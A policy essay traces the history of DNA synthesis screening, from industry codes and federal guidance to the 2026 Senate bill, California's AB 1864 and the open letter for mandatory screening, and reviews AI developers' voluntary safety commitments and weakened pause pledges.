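Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). They agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct that Maurer helped to write. Under the code, software would flag orders, a molecular biologist or similar expert would assess every match, and the company would ship a risky sequence only after people had verified that the customer was legitimate. Lok reported in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that gene-synthesis companies already did most of this.

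In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper method of screening. Software would check each order against a predefined list of worrying sequences, which the companies would update often, and no expert would review the matches. Critics objected that this was weaker than the screening many companies already did, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the plan. They then held secret meetings with other large suppliers about a different alternative to the German code.

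The IASB finished its code on November 3, 2009, at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Maurer said he would invite the whole industry to join, and that "if enough people do that, the war will be over." The IASB's five members adopted the code at once, and a Shanghai company followed. GENEART and Blue Heron did not sign, although both told Lok that their practices differed little from it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, they objected to the plan to leave technical details to an expert group that would not answer directly to the companies.

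On November 19 five large suppliers (GENEART, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) announced the IGSC and its Harmonized Screening Protocol. The protocol included expert review of flagged orders and differed from the German code only in small details. Members also had to reject any order for an entire virus or working toxin on the government's list of the most dangerous agents. The smaller companies had therefore got the strict screening they argued for, but they no longer controlled the rules. The German association had let any company help draft its code, whereas the IGSC's founders wrote their protocol in secret, asked everyone else to adopt it and gave only members a say in later changes.

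The two largest companies wanted the cheaper rule and a group of smaller companies wanted the more expensive one, which does not fit the theory that large companies support strict rules to burden small ones. Companies with large volumes and falling prices probably had the most to save by cutting out human reviewers. The German companies had a commercial interest too, because those that followed their code would display a seal of approval on their websites to attract customers.

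The codes also differed on outside checks. In early 2010, the IASB planned to certify companies every year and was considering sending them fake orders to see whether they caught them, but these checks may never have taken place. The IGSC requires companies to demonstrate that they can screen before they join, but EBRC reports that the consortium does not require any retesting afterward.

### Federal guidance, then federal money

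Eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance for the industry. The department received 22 responses during a 60-day comment period, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The draft recommended that companies flag an order when its closest match was an agent on the government's list. Scientists who discussed the draft at a workshop in January 2010 complained that this was weaker than either industry code, because worrying agents not on the list would escape routine review. One participant warned that companies which had argued for cheap screening would adopt the federal standard and that the rest would have to follow to stay competitive.

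The final version, which HHS issued in October 2010, kept this basic method. It was the first national guidance of its kind in the world, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Compliance was voluntary. People in the industry now sometimes say the IGSC protocol is based on this guidance, as a DNA maker's chief does in The Scientist, but the companies' first version of the protocol came out before even the draft guidance and was stricter in some respects.

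Officials had preferred voluntary guidance partly because they could revise it quickly, but they did not revise it until 2023. The industry was hardly faster, as the IGSC had updated its protocol only once by 2019, according to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. HHS's 2023 revision widened the range of sequences that companies should look for and gave advice to customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, HHS's preparedness office, explains that all parties should keep records when dangerous sequences change hands, though none of the guidance was compulsory.

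The White House added some compulsion on April 29, 2024, with a framework that used the government's buying power. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. The advisory board had recommended such a link to funding more than seventeen years earlier. To qualify, a supplier had to publish a statement that it complied, so the scheme still relied on the companies' word.

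The framework barely took effect. Its first stage was due to begin on April 26, 2025, and a second, stricter stage in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took fifteen months longer. Trump had already withdrawn the Biden order behind the framework, and Mehta and Hopkins note that this put the framework's standing in doubt.

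The replacement, NSTM-6, appeared on November 5, 2026. Recipients of federal life-sciences money must now buy from certified suppliers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative sets out the requirements for certification. A supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the period the IGSC chose in 2009. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their screening, and these tests replace the companies' own statements. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

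*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer involved in these discussions since 2006, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. A later president can revise it, and it does not apply to buyers without federal funding, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens.

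### How much of the industry the code covers

Supporters of the code often say that IGSC members account for about 80% of the industry. The figure comes from the founders' own announcement, IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (November 2009), in which the five companies claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Technology Networks reported that one of them, Integrated DNA Technologies, repeated the number to a presidential commission.

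By 2022 the consortium had 23 members and was still suggesting a share of about 80%. The market had changed a great deal by then, so the share had very likely changed too. The founders' figure was for capacity, which is how much a company could make rather than how much it sells, but Issues in Science and Technology reported it as a share of the market, and Williams and Kane as a share of the industry. EBRC says nobody knows what percentage of commercial DNA is screened. Hovde and colleagues make the safer claim that the members have "the majority" of capacity.

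Even if correct, the 80% figure would overstate the protection, because a customer rejected by a member has good reason to try a company outside the consortium. A high share does make such a company harder to find, and the consortium has extended its reach to countries without their own rules. BGI, one of the largest Chinese suppliers, has joined and attested that it follows the protocol.

No law penalizes a member for breaking the protocol, and no outside body routinely audits members and publishes the results. Jason Gammack, the head of one DNA maker, wrote in The Scientist that the system is useful but "largely an honor system." In this respect it resembles Responsible Care in its early years. But the IGSC tests applicants, and its members promise specific acts, such as refusing certain orders, while the chemical companies mostly promised to have goals.

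Membership can also bring in business. In 2021 California's legislature passed a bill requiring every DNA maker operating in the state to screen its orders, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, worried about a patchwork of state and federal rules. A narrower bill the next year proposed that California State University campuses buy only from IGSC members, and a version of it became law. Rutgers, the state university of New Jersey, strongly recommends that its laboratories buy from members. The IGSC, a private consortium founded by the largest suppliers, therefore helps decide who may sell to public universities.

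### Safety theater or a real cost

Tests have found gaps in voluntary screening, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* adds that existing guidelines and standards have led companies to apply it unevenly. Critics can fairly conclude that customers should not assume every supplier, or every member, screens well, but not that the screening is done only for appearances.

Members reply that screening costs them money. Gammack says it also delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. He has an interest in saying so and gives no figures, but there is evidence to support him. In 2009, two large companies tried to remove human reviewers from the standard because they were slow and expensive. The companies would have had no reason to do that if the reviews were just a formality.

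It is much harder to show that the expense has prevented anything. By early 2010 Blue Heron had flagged a large number of orders but had not identified any customer with malicious intent. Perhaps there were none, or perhaps the checks deterred them. Would-be bioterrorists are so rare that even an excellent system could run for decades without catching one, so a lack of arrests is little evidence of whether it works. Fake orders, like those the German association considered and NIST will now use, are a better test.

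A second version of the charge is that the companies would have screened anyway. This is largely true of the founders, most of which were checking orders years before they signed the protocol. The protocol gave them a common minimum and made it more embarrassing to quit. The code may have had more effect on companies that joined later and had to pass the entry test, but establishing that would require records of their screening from before and after they joined.

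The most serious version of the criticism is that the code displaced a law. The groups that wrote the 2006 open letter wanted government regulation, and the government's own advisory board wanted it too, at least for screening. Instead, they got more than a decade of voluntary guidance. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' efforts were partly meant to influence what the government did, and the fact that companies were already screening probably made a law seem less urgent. But officials had their own reasons for avoiding one, and there is no sign that Congress was close to passing a general screening law at the time.

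The companies' later conduct also counts against the charge that they adopted the code to avoid a law. Major American DNA makers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market, including a Senate bill, and executives of two of them signed the open letter of June 2026. A company trying to avoid a law would be unlikely to ask for one later, unless its interests had changed. The companies' interests may have changed, because as DNA gets cheaper, a company that screens stands to lose more business to one that doesn't.

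## The 2026 campaign to make DNA screening mandatory

On June 3, 2026, two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, published an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. *Open Letter* (2026), in the biotechnology magazine GEN, presented the letter as a rare point of agreement between AI companies and their skeptics. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI; Meta's chief AI officer; and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*.

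The heads of four DNA makers, Twist, Ansa, Ribbon Bio and Azenta Life Sciences, signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief technology officer of a fifth, ATUM, and a staff scientist at a sixth, Integrated DNA Technologies, also signed. ATUM, then called DNA2.0, was one of the two companies that tried in 2009 to take human reviewers out of the industry's screening standard. One of Twist's signatories, James Diggans, also chairs the board of the IGSC.

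The signatories want Congress to require screening by companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it. They also want sellers to keep records of what they sold and to whom. If an attacker got past the screening, perhaps by buying a dangerous sequence in harmless-looking pieces, investigators could use the records to trace the source. The signatories asked Congress to act "this session" and encouraged states to adopt their own requirements based on existing guidelines.

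The letter is short and leaves most of the difficult choices open. It proposes no penalties, inspections or minimum length of DNA to screen, and it endorses no bill by name. It contains no request for protection from lawsuits or for a federal law that would override state laws, and it proposes no new duty for AI developers.

### What the Senate bill would require

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill on DNA screening on January 29, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed it, according to Cotton's office. So did Aclid, which sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate.

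The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S.3741, would cover anyone, including foreign companies, who makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to buyers in the United States. It would also cover those who make or resell synthesis machines for American buyers. The bill does not seem to cover firms that only resell DNA made by others, or American companies that sell only abroad.

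The Secretary of Commerce would decide most of the requirements and would have one year to write the regulations. Commerce would draw up the list of dangerous sequences after consulting other agencies, academics and industry experts. The public could recommend additions, and officials could use a faster procedure to add a new threat provisionally. Commerce would also decide how sellers must verify their customers. It could exempt clearly harmless products from the customer check and let sellers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. It would have to review all these rules at least every two years.

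The bill also deals with split orders. A customer could buy half of a dangerous gene from one company and half from another, so that neither sees enough to recognize it. Sellers' screening systems would have to be able to send information about suspicious orders to a shared service, which would look for matching pieces across companies while protecting customers' privacy. Commerce could run the service or appoint an independent organization to do so.

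To check compliance, Commerce would set up audits and tests at random intervals, with the tests trying to get dangerous orders past a company's screening. A company that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. If it didn't, it could lose its certified status and, with it, every customer who receives federal funds, since they could buy only from compliant sellers. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court could order the seller to stop the violation or to pay up to $750,000 if it is a company or $500,000 if it is an individual.

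The penalty may be too small to deter a large seller. A company that fills 100,000 orders a year and saves $10 on each by not screening would save $1 million, which is more than the maximum penalty if a court treats the whole year's failure to screen as one violation. The bill does not specify whether the limit applies to each order or to the company's conduct as a whole. Such a company would probably worry more about a court order or the loss of federally funded customers.

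The open letter's title includes record-keeping, but S.3741 does not expressly require it. Commerce might add that requirement, since an auditor can hardly check past orders without records. NSTM-6, the White House policy of November 2026, does require records, but only from suppliers that want to sell to federally funded scientists.

S.3741 also has no safe harbor against lawsuits and does not preempt state law, two legal protections an industry might seek in return for regulation. It would replace only voluntary federal guidelines. The companies that endorsed the bill did so without these protections, but may still ask for them later. Ansa's chief executive, Jason Gammack, wrote in The Scientist that the country needs "one strong federal standard" and that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to evade.

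The risk of capture that Hopkins describes would be greater after the bill passed than before, because Commerce would make so many of the decisions. Large companies have staff who can take part in every review of the list, and a small change in what counts as harmless could save them a lot of money. The random tests offer some protection, because a rule that had become too weak would be easier to detect if the testers published their results. But the bill requires only a yearly report to Congress that includes the number of companies verified.

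### Competing bills and California's law

Congress had not passed S.3741 by mid-November 2026. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, was introduced on August 31 and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. That is later than the signatories of the open letter had asked for. Bills still pending when this Congress ends will lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

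A milder bill was further along than S.3741. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes its purpose as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards that the industry and others would help develop. House leaders listed an amended version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), for the floor in the week of July 20. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies publicly endorsed S.3741, the binding bill, although a DNA maker that hoped to prevent a strict law would have had good reason to support the House bill and keep quiet about S.3741.

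California acted before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly approved the final text 77 to 0. CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) lists a 47-second floor discussion on the day of the vote. The law covers companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the state, or sell them to customers there.

GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) shows that the California law makes the 2024 federal screening framework binding and adds almost no technical rules of its own. Actions described with "should" in the framework become duties, while those described as "encouraged" remain recommendations. Companies must also post a public statement that they comply. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. At that maximum rate, it would take 150 days to reach the maximum payment in S.3741.

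The legislature adopted the September 2024 version of the framework, and later federal changes will not apply unless it amends the law. Five weeks after Newsom signed, the White House replaced the framework with NSTM-6. A company that sells to both federally funded scientists and Californians will therefore have to follow the old framework, probably from January 2027, as well as the new federal policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. This is the kind of problem Gammack complained about, although the two sets of rules overlap a good deal.

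California also postponed the framework's stricter stage by a year, until October 13, 2027. That stage requires companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) observed eleven days before the original deadline that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

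Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 70, in 2021. It would have required companies to belong to the IGSC or prove to the state that their screening was at least as strong as the IGSC's, according to LegiScan's *Gene synthesis providers*. The companies that controlled the IGSC would thus have set the legal minimum for their competitors. AB 1864 gives the IGSC no such role. New York may add another set of rules. Its Assembly passed a DNA screening bill in March 2026 and sent it to the state Senate, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*.

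### Why sellers that screen want a law

Gammack's commercial argument is that "providers that skip screening may win the order." A simple game with invented numbers shows why this could make a company want regulation. Suppose two sellers each fill 100 orders and earn $100 on each before paying for screening, which costs $10 an order. A seller that skips screening ships sooner and doesn't question customers about their orders, so it takes 15 orders from a competitor that screens. But each seller that skips also makes a scandal more likely, and a scandal would drive customers away from both. Assume this risk costs each company $1,500 on average for every seller that skips.

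If both sellers screen, each earns 100 × $90 = $9,000. If neither screens, each earns 100 × $100 − $3,000 = $7,000. If only one skips screening, it earns 115 × $100 − $1,500 = $10,000, and the seller that screens earns 85 × $90 − $1,500 = $6,150.

| | B screens | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A $9,000, B $9,000 | A $6,150, B $10,000 |
| A skips | A $10,000, B $6,150 | A $7,000, B $7,000 |

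A earns $1,000 more by skipping screening if B screens, and $850 more if B also skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn $7,000, although both would prefer the $9,000 they would earn if both screened. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to screen does not solve it, because each seller would still gain by breaking the promise. A law solves it if the expected penalty for skipping is more than $1,000, so if inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must be more than $10,000. Audits therefore matter as much as the duty to screen, and Gammack wrote that a regulation without audits or consequences would be no better than a voluntary guideline.

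The result depends on how many orders a seller would take from its competitor by skipping screening. If it took fewer than five, each seller would earn more by screening, whatever the other did, and neither would need a law. Gammack gives no figures for the orders his company has lost. Many large DNA makers have screened for years though no law required it, which is hard to explain if they were losing many customers. Some of their customers, such as universities, prefer suppliers that screen, and a large company has a reputation to protect.

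Companies that sell only to privately funded buyers are probably the most tempted to skip screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that they have little reason to pay for it even under NSTM-6. The test orders cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest that some sellers do skip checks, but they don't show how much business those sellers take from others.

The law might require little new work from the companies that asked for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed S.3741 as a set of standards that many leading American firms already meet. That fits the level-playing-field motive well. Gammack also asks for more than common practice, including software that predicts what a sequence does and objective standards for judging customers. He might be going beyond his company's commercial interest here, but supporting a rule that made Ansa pay for these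 measures would be better evidence of that than recommending them in an article.

The European Commission used the same reasoning when it proposed the EU Biotech Act. According to Iraola Iribarren's *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors*, the Commission argued that differing or missing national rules keep companies from competing on equal terms and weaken prevention. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen to sell in the American market.

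### The burden on small sellers

In the game, the two sellers are the same size and pay the same amount to screen each order. Real screening has fixed costs, such as the salary of an expert to judge flagged sequences. A salary of $150,000 a year adds $1.50 to the cost of each order for a company with 100,000 orders a year, and $75 for one with 2,000. A law requiring every seller to screen could put some small sellers out of business, and the larger companies would pick up their customers.

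S.3741 has no exemption for small companies. An exemption would largely defeat the bill's purpose, since an attacker could order from an exempt seller. Instead, Commerce would have to help companies that ask, including with ambiguous screening results, which are the ones that take up an expert's time. Sellers can also use free screening software. The exemption for harmless products would save some work on customer checks, but the company would still have to screen the sequence to know it was harmless.

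The list of signatories also does not suggest a campaign by the largest company alone. Ansa and Ribbon Bio are much smaller than Twist and would have to meet the same standard. But both have chosen to screen, and a small seller that does not screen has little to gain from signing a public letter. Such a seller's costs could be the best evidence of the burden, but it has an obvious reason not to disclose them.

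### Why AI developers signed

The screening duty would fall on another industry, so AI executives can support the strictest version of S.3741 without their companies spending anything on compliance. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of concern than those of the DNA makers, who would have to submit to the audits.

They still have a clear interest in the outcome. An AI model might help someone plan a biological attack, but that person would also need the physical material. Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative and signed the letter, wrote that AI now spreads laboratory lessons that once took researchers years to learn. If attackers can get the knowledge more easily, it becomes more important to stop them when they try to buy DNA.

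Suppose that one in ten would-be attackers who got useful help from a model could also obtain the DNA they needed, and that mandatory screening cut this to one in fifty. The risk of an attack through this route would fall by 80% without any change to the model, so the developer could release more capable models with less worry about misuse. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) similarly told the White House, in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, that an updated screening framework would assure leading AI companies that someone was reducing the biological risks downstream.

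Mandatory screening might also reduce the blame AI developers would face after an attack, because a DNA seller with a legal duty to stop it would have had the last clear opportunity to do so. No AI executive has given this as a reason for signing, and it may not have influenced any of them. But it would make the law attractive even to a developer that thought an attack unlikely.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the executives as asking for safeguards against a threat that their own technology had helped create. If that is right, critics could fairly ask why AI developers should not also have to screen their own users. A developer could, for instance, verify a customer's identity before giving it access to a model's most advanced biological abilities. The AI companies would pay for these checks, which would resemble what the letter's signatories demand of DNA makers.

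Developers can reply that they already take precautions, and Hopkins and colleagues report that many have put considerable resources into reducing biological risks in their models. But these measures are voluntary, so the argument for making DNA screening compulsory applies to them too. Developers have a better reply for models that anyone can download, because they can't check who uses a copy on someone else's computer, whereas a DNA seller can check every order, whichever model the customer used. That is a strong reason to screen DNA, but it does not excuse developers from checking the users they can identify.

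Supporters also reply that the case for screening predates the current concern about AI. The screening efforts that Epstein and colleagues describe began in the 2000s. The signatories call the evidence about AI's effect on present biological threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. If they are right, the AI companies' motives have little bearing on whether S.3741 is a good bill. Congress could pass it and separately require AI developers to check their users.

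Screening may become less effective, however. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) warns that new techniques let scientists assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. AI agents may also help customers disguise an order. Monrad and colleagues wrote the paper for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening and whose chief executive signed the letter. Sentinel Bio is working on methods to screen shorter pieces and on protections for benchtop machines, but it is prepared to give screening a lower priority if screening becomes less reliable than it had hoped.

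This is a good reason to review the rules often, as S.3741 would require, and for AI companies not to rely too heavily on DNA screening, which their own products may weaken. NSTM-6 already covers orders as short as 50 nucleotides.

### Who could be sued over a misused order

If someone used mail-order DNA in an attack, the victims could sue the attacker, but he probably couldn't afford to compensate them. They would then seek damages from the companies involved, such as the DNA seller, the manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer or the developer of an AI model that had given advice. No American court appears to have decided such a case, so the outcome would depend on general principles of negligence.

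The victims would have to show that the seller owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. The seller would probably argue that the attacker caused them. American courts often accept this defense when a criminal misuses an ordinary product, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable. The seller would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because its industry has run a screening program to prevent it since 2009. The victims would have a harder case if the attacker had split the order among several sellers, because each might have supplied a piece that looked harmless.

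Courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. On this test, a company is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it would reduce the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the harm. If a check costs $10 and an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, skipping the check is negligent if it would have reduced the chance of an attack by more than one in ten billion. A routine order from a well-known laboratory might fall below that line. An order for part of a dangerous virus from an unknown buyer almost certainly would not.

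A screening law would affect these lawsuits even though neither S.3741 nor AB 1864 mentions them directly. In many states, a company that breaks a safety law has a much harder time showing that it took reasonable care. A company that obeys the law can cite its compliance as evidence in its favor, but courts usually do not treat compliance as a complete defense. AB 1864 also opens with a finding that DNA makers "must take due care" to avoid creating unreasonable risks of serious injury. Only the Attorney General can collect the law's penalties, but victims would quote the finding in their own negligence suits. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give it, because it appears in the introductory findings and not among the duties.

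Lawsuits alone are a weak deterrent to the worst harms. A company worth $50 million can lose no more than that, whether its mistake causes $100 million of damage or $100 billion. Nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund in exchange for their liability cap. S.3741 would not cap DNA makers' liability, but it also would not require insurance, so the victims of a large attack could win in court and still receive very little.

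A liability proposal from the Johns Hopkins center covers AI developers rather than DNA makers. Hopkins and colleagues want the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write biosecurity standards after public consultation. NIST would then accredit independent evaluators, who would certify developers that met the standards. A certified developer sued by victims could use its certificate as strong evidence that it had followed good industry practice. Government accreditation is meant to keep developers from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. Under the proposal, Congress would also override a narrow set of state AI laws, including those on biosecurity.

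Certification could help DNA makers in the same way, even without a liability clause. A company that had recently passed the random tests in S.3741 could show a jury that its screening worked when tested. The public statement that AB 1864 requires would be less useful in court, because the company writes it itself.

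## AI developers' voluntary pledges, 2023 to 2026

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models. The agency would write safety standards and could revoke the license of any developer that broke them. Stigler would have expected an established company to like licensing, because it controls who may enter the market. Altman added that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. This is some evidence that he was not trying to keep competitors out, but it is weak evidence because he gave up nothing by saying it.

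Congress did not create the agency, and Altman later asked for less regulation. In a 2026 interview with Politico, he favored a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and thought the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for the technology's benefits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*.

In July 2023, two months after the hearing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

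Some regulation followed. In October 2023 President Biden issued the executive order that later led to the DNA screening framework. The order also created an institute to write standards for AI models and test them before release. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that officials had known promises alone would not be enough. The pledge was a stopgap, and officials had designed the order to strengthen it. Trump withdrew the order when he returned to office, but nobody canceled the commitments.

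### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording.

| The companies promised to | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders | 3 |
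| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 |
| Guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 2 |
| Help people recognize AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Publish what their models can do, where they fail and how they tested them | 7 |
| Study and reduce risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 |
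| Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it | 3 |

A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vaguely worded commitments, such as one to "advance privacy".

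The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta had 67% each. These top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did worst on guarding model weights, with an average score of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of those zeros mean little, because a few of the eleven hardly develop models, and publishing security details would help thieves. The next-lowest average, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, is harder to excuse. Companies have good reason to publish the terms of a reward, since it works only if people know about it, yet eight got no points.

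The best result, 92% for helping people recognize AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. The four indicators behind this result are worth 13 percentage points of the total, so a company that scored 37% overall could have earned more than a third of its points automatically.

### What the scores leave out

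Because every indicator counts equally, publishing information affects a company's score more than protecting its models from theft. Meta got 67% overall despite scoring zero for weight security. Every company got the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise them.

The scores are also a poor measure of how well a company did what it promised, because a yes-or-no scale gives the same point for a week of hurried testing as for six months of careful work. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the first anniversary of the commitments, cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

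The commitment to bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws, shows how loosely the pledges were worded. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, although the company had promised to cover them. The programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A few months later, Wang and colleagues nevertheless gave OpenAI both points for bounties. Either OpenAI had improved its program or the assessors had interpreted the promise differently, as its wording allowed.

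Nobody scored the companies before July 2023 either, so we can't tell how much the commitments changed what they did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%, though the first group had only two more months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original seven were already doing much of what the commitments asked for. That supports the second meaning of safety theater, that the companies would have done much of this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done, which would help show what they changed because of the pledge.

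Companies tested models and published results, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the government institute examine their models directly, so the charge that the commitments did nothing is too strong. The charge that they displaced a law is also weak for 2023, because the same White House followed them with an executive order within months and the companies had agreed to commitments that regulation would replace.

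### Promises to pause

The White House commitments did not require anyone to stop developing a model. Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first published safety framework. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would need. Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause training until they were. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

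The frameworks changed some decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards described in its policy because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But adding safeguards costs a developer much less than stopping, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

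The case for this change rests on competition. If a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the public may gain very little. Suppose that training a model without adequate safeguards carries a 1% chance of disaster at the careful developer and 5% at a careless one. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 6%.

If the careful developer pauses, the chance is still 5%. The pause would even increase the chance if the careless developer hired the careful one's staff and moved faster. However, if both developers are equally careless, at 5% each, a pause by one reduces the total from almost 10% to 5%. The argument therefore works only for a company that is much safer than its competitors, which most developers would probably claim to be.

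If developers promise to stop only when they are well ahead of their competitors, neither has to stop when two are level, even though both are then under the most pressure to cut corners.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The table gives the overall grades and two of the six category grades behind them.

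| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades depend a good deal on who gave them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long wanted aggressive action and that prominent panelists share its fears. Mistral, a French developer, complained that the method penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The three companies with failing grades were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey, so the grades partly measure willingness to answer it. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can check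 it by comparing the old and new versions of a published policy.

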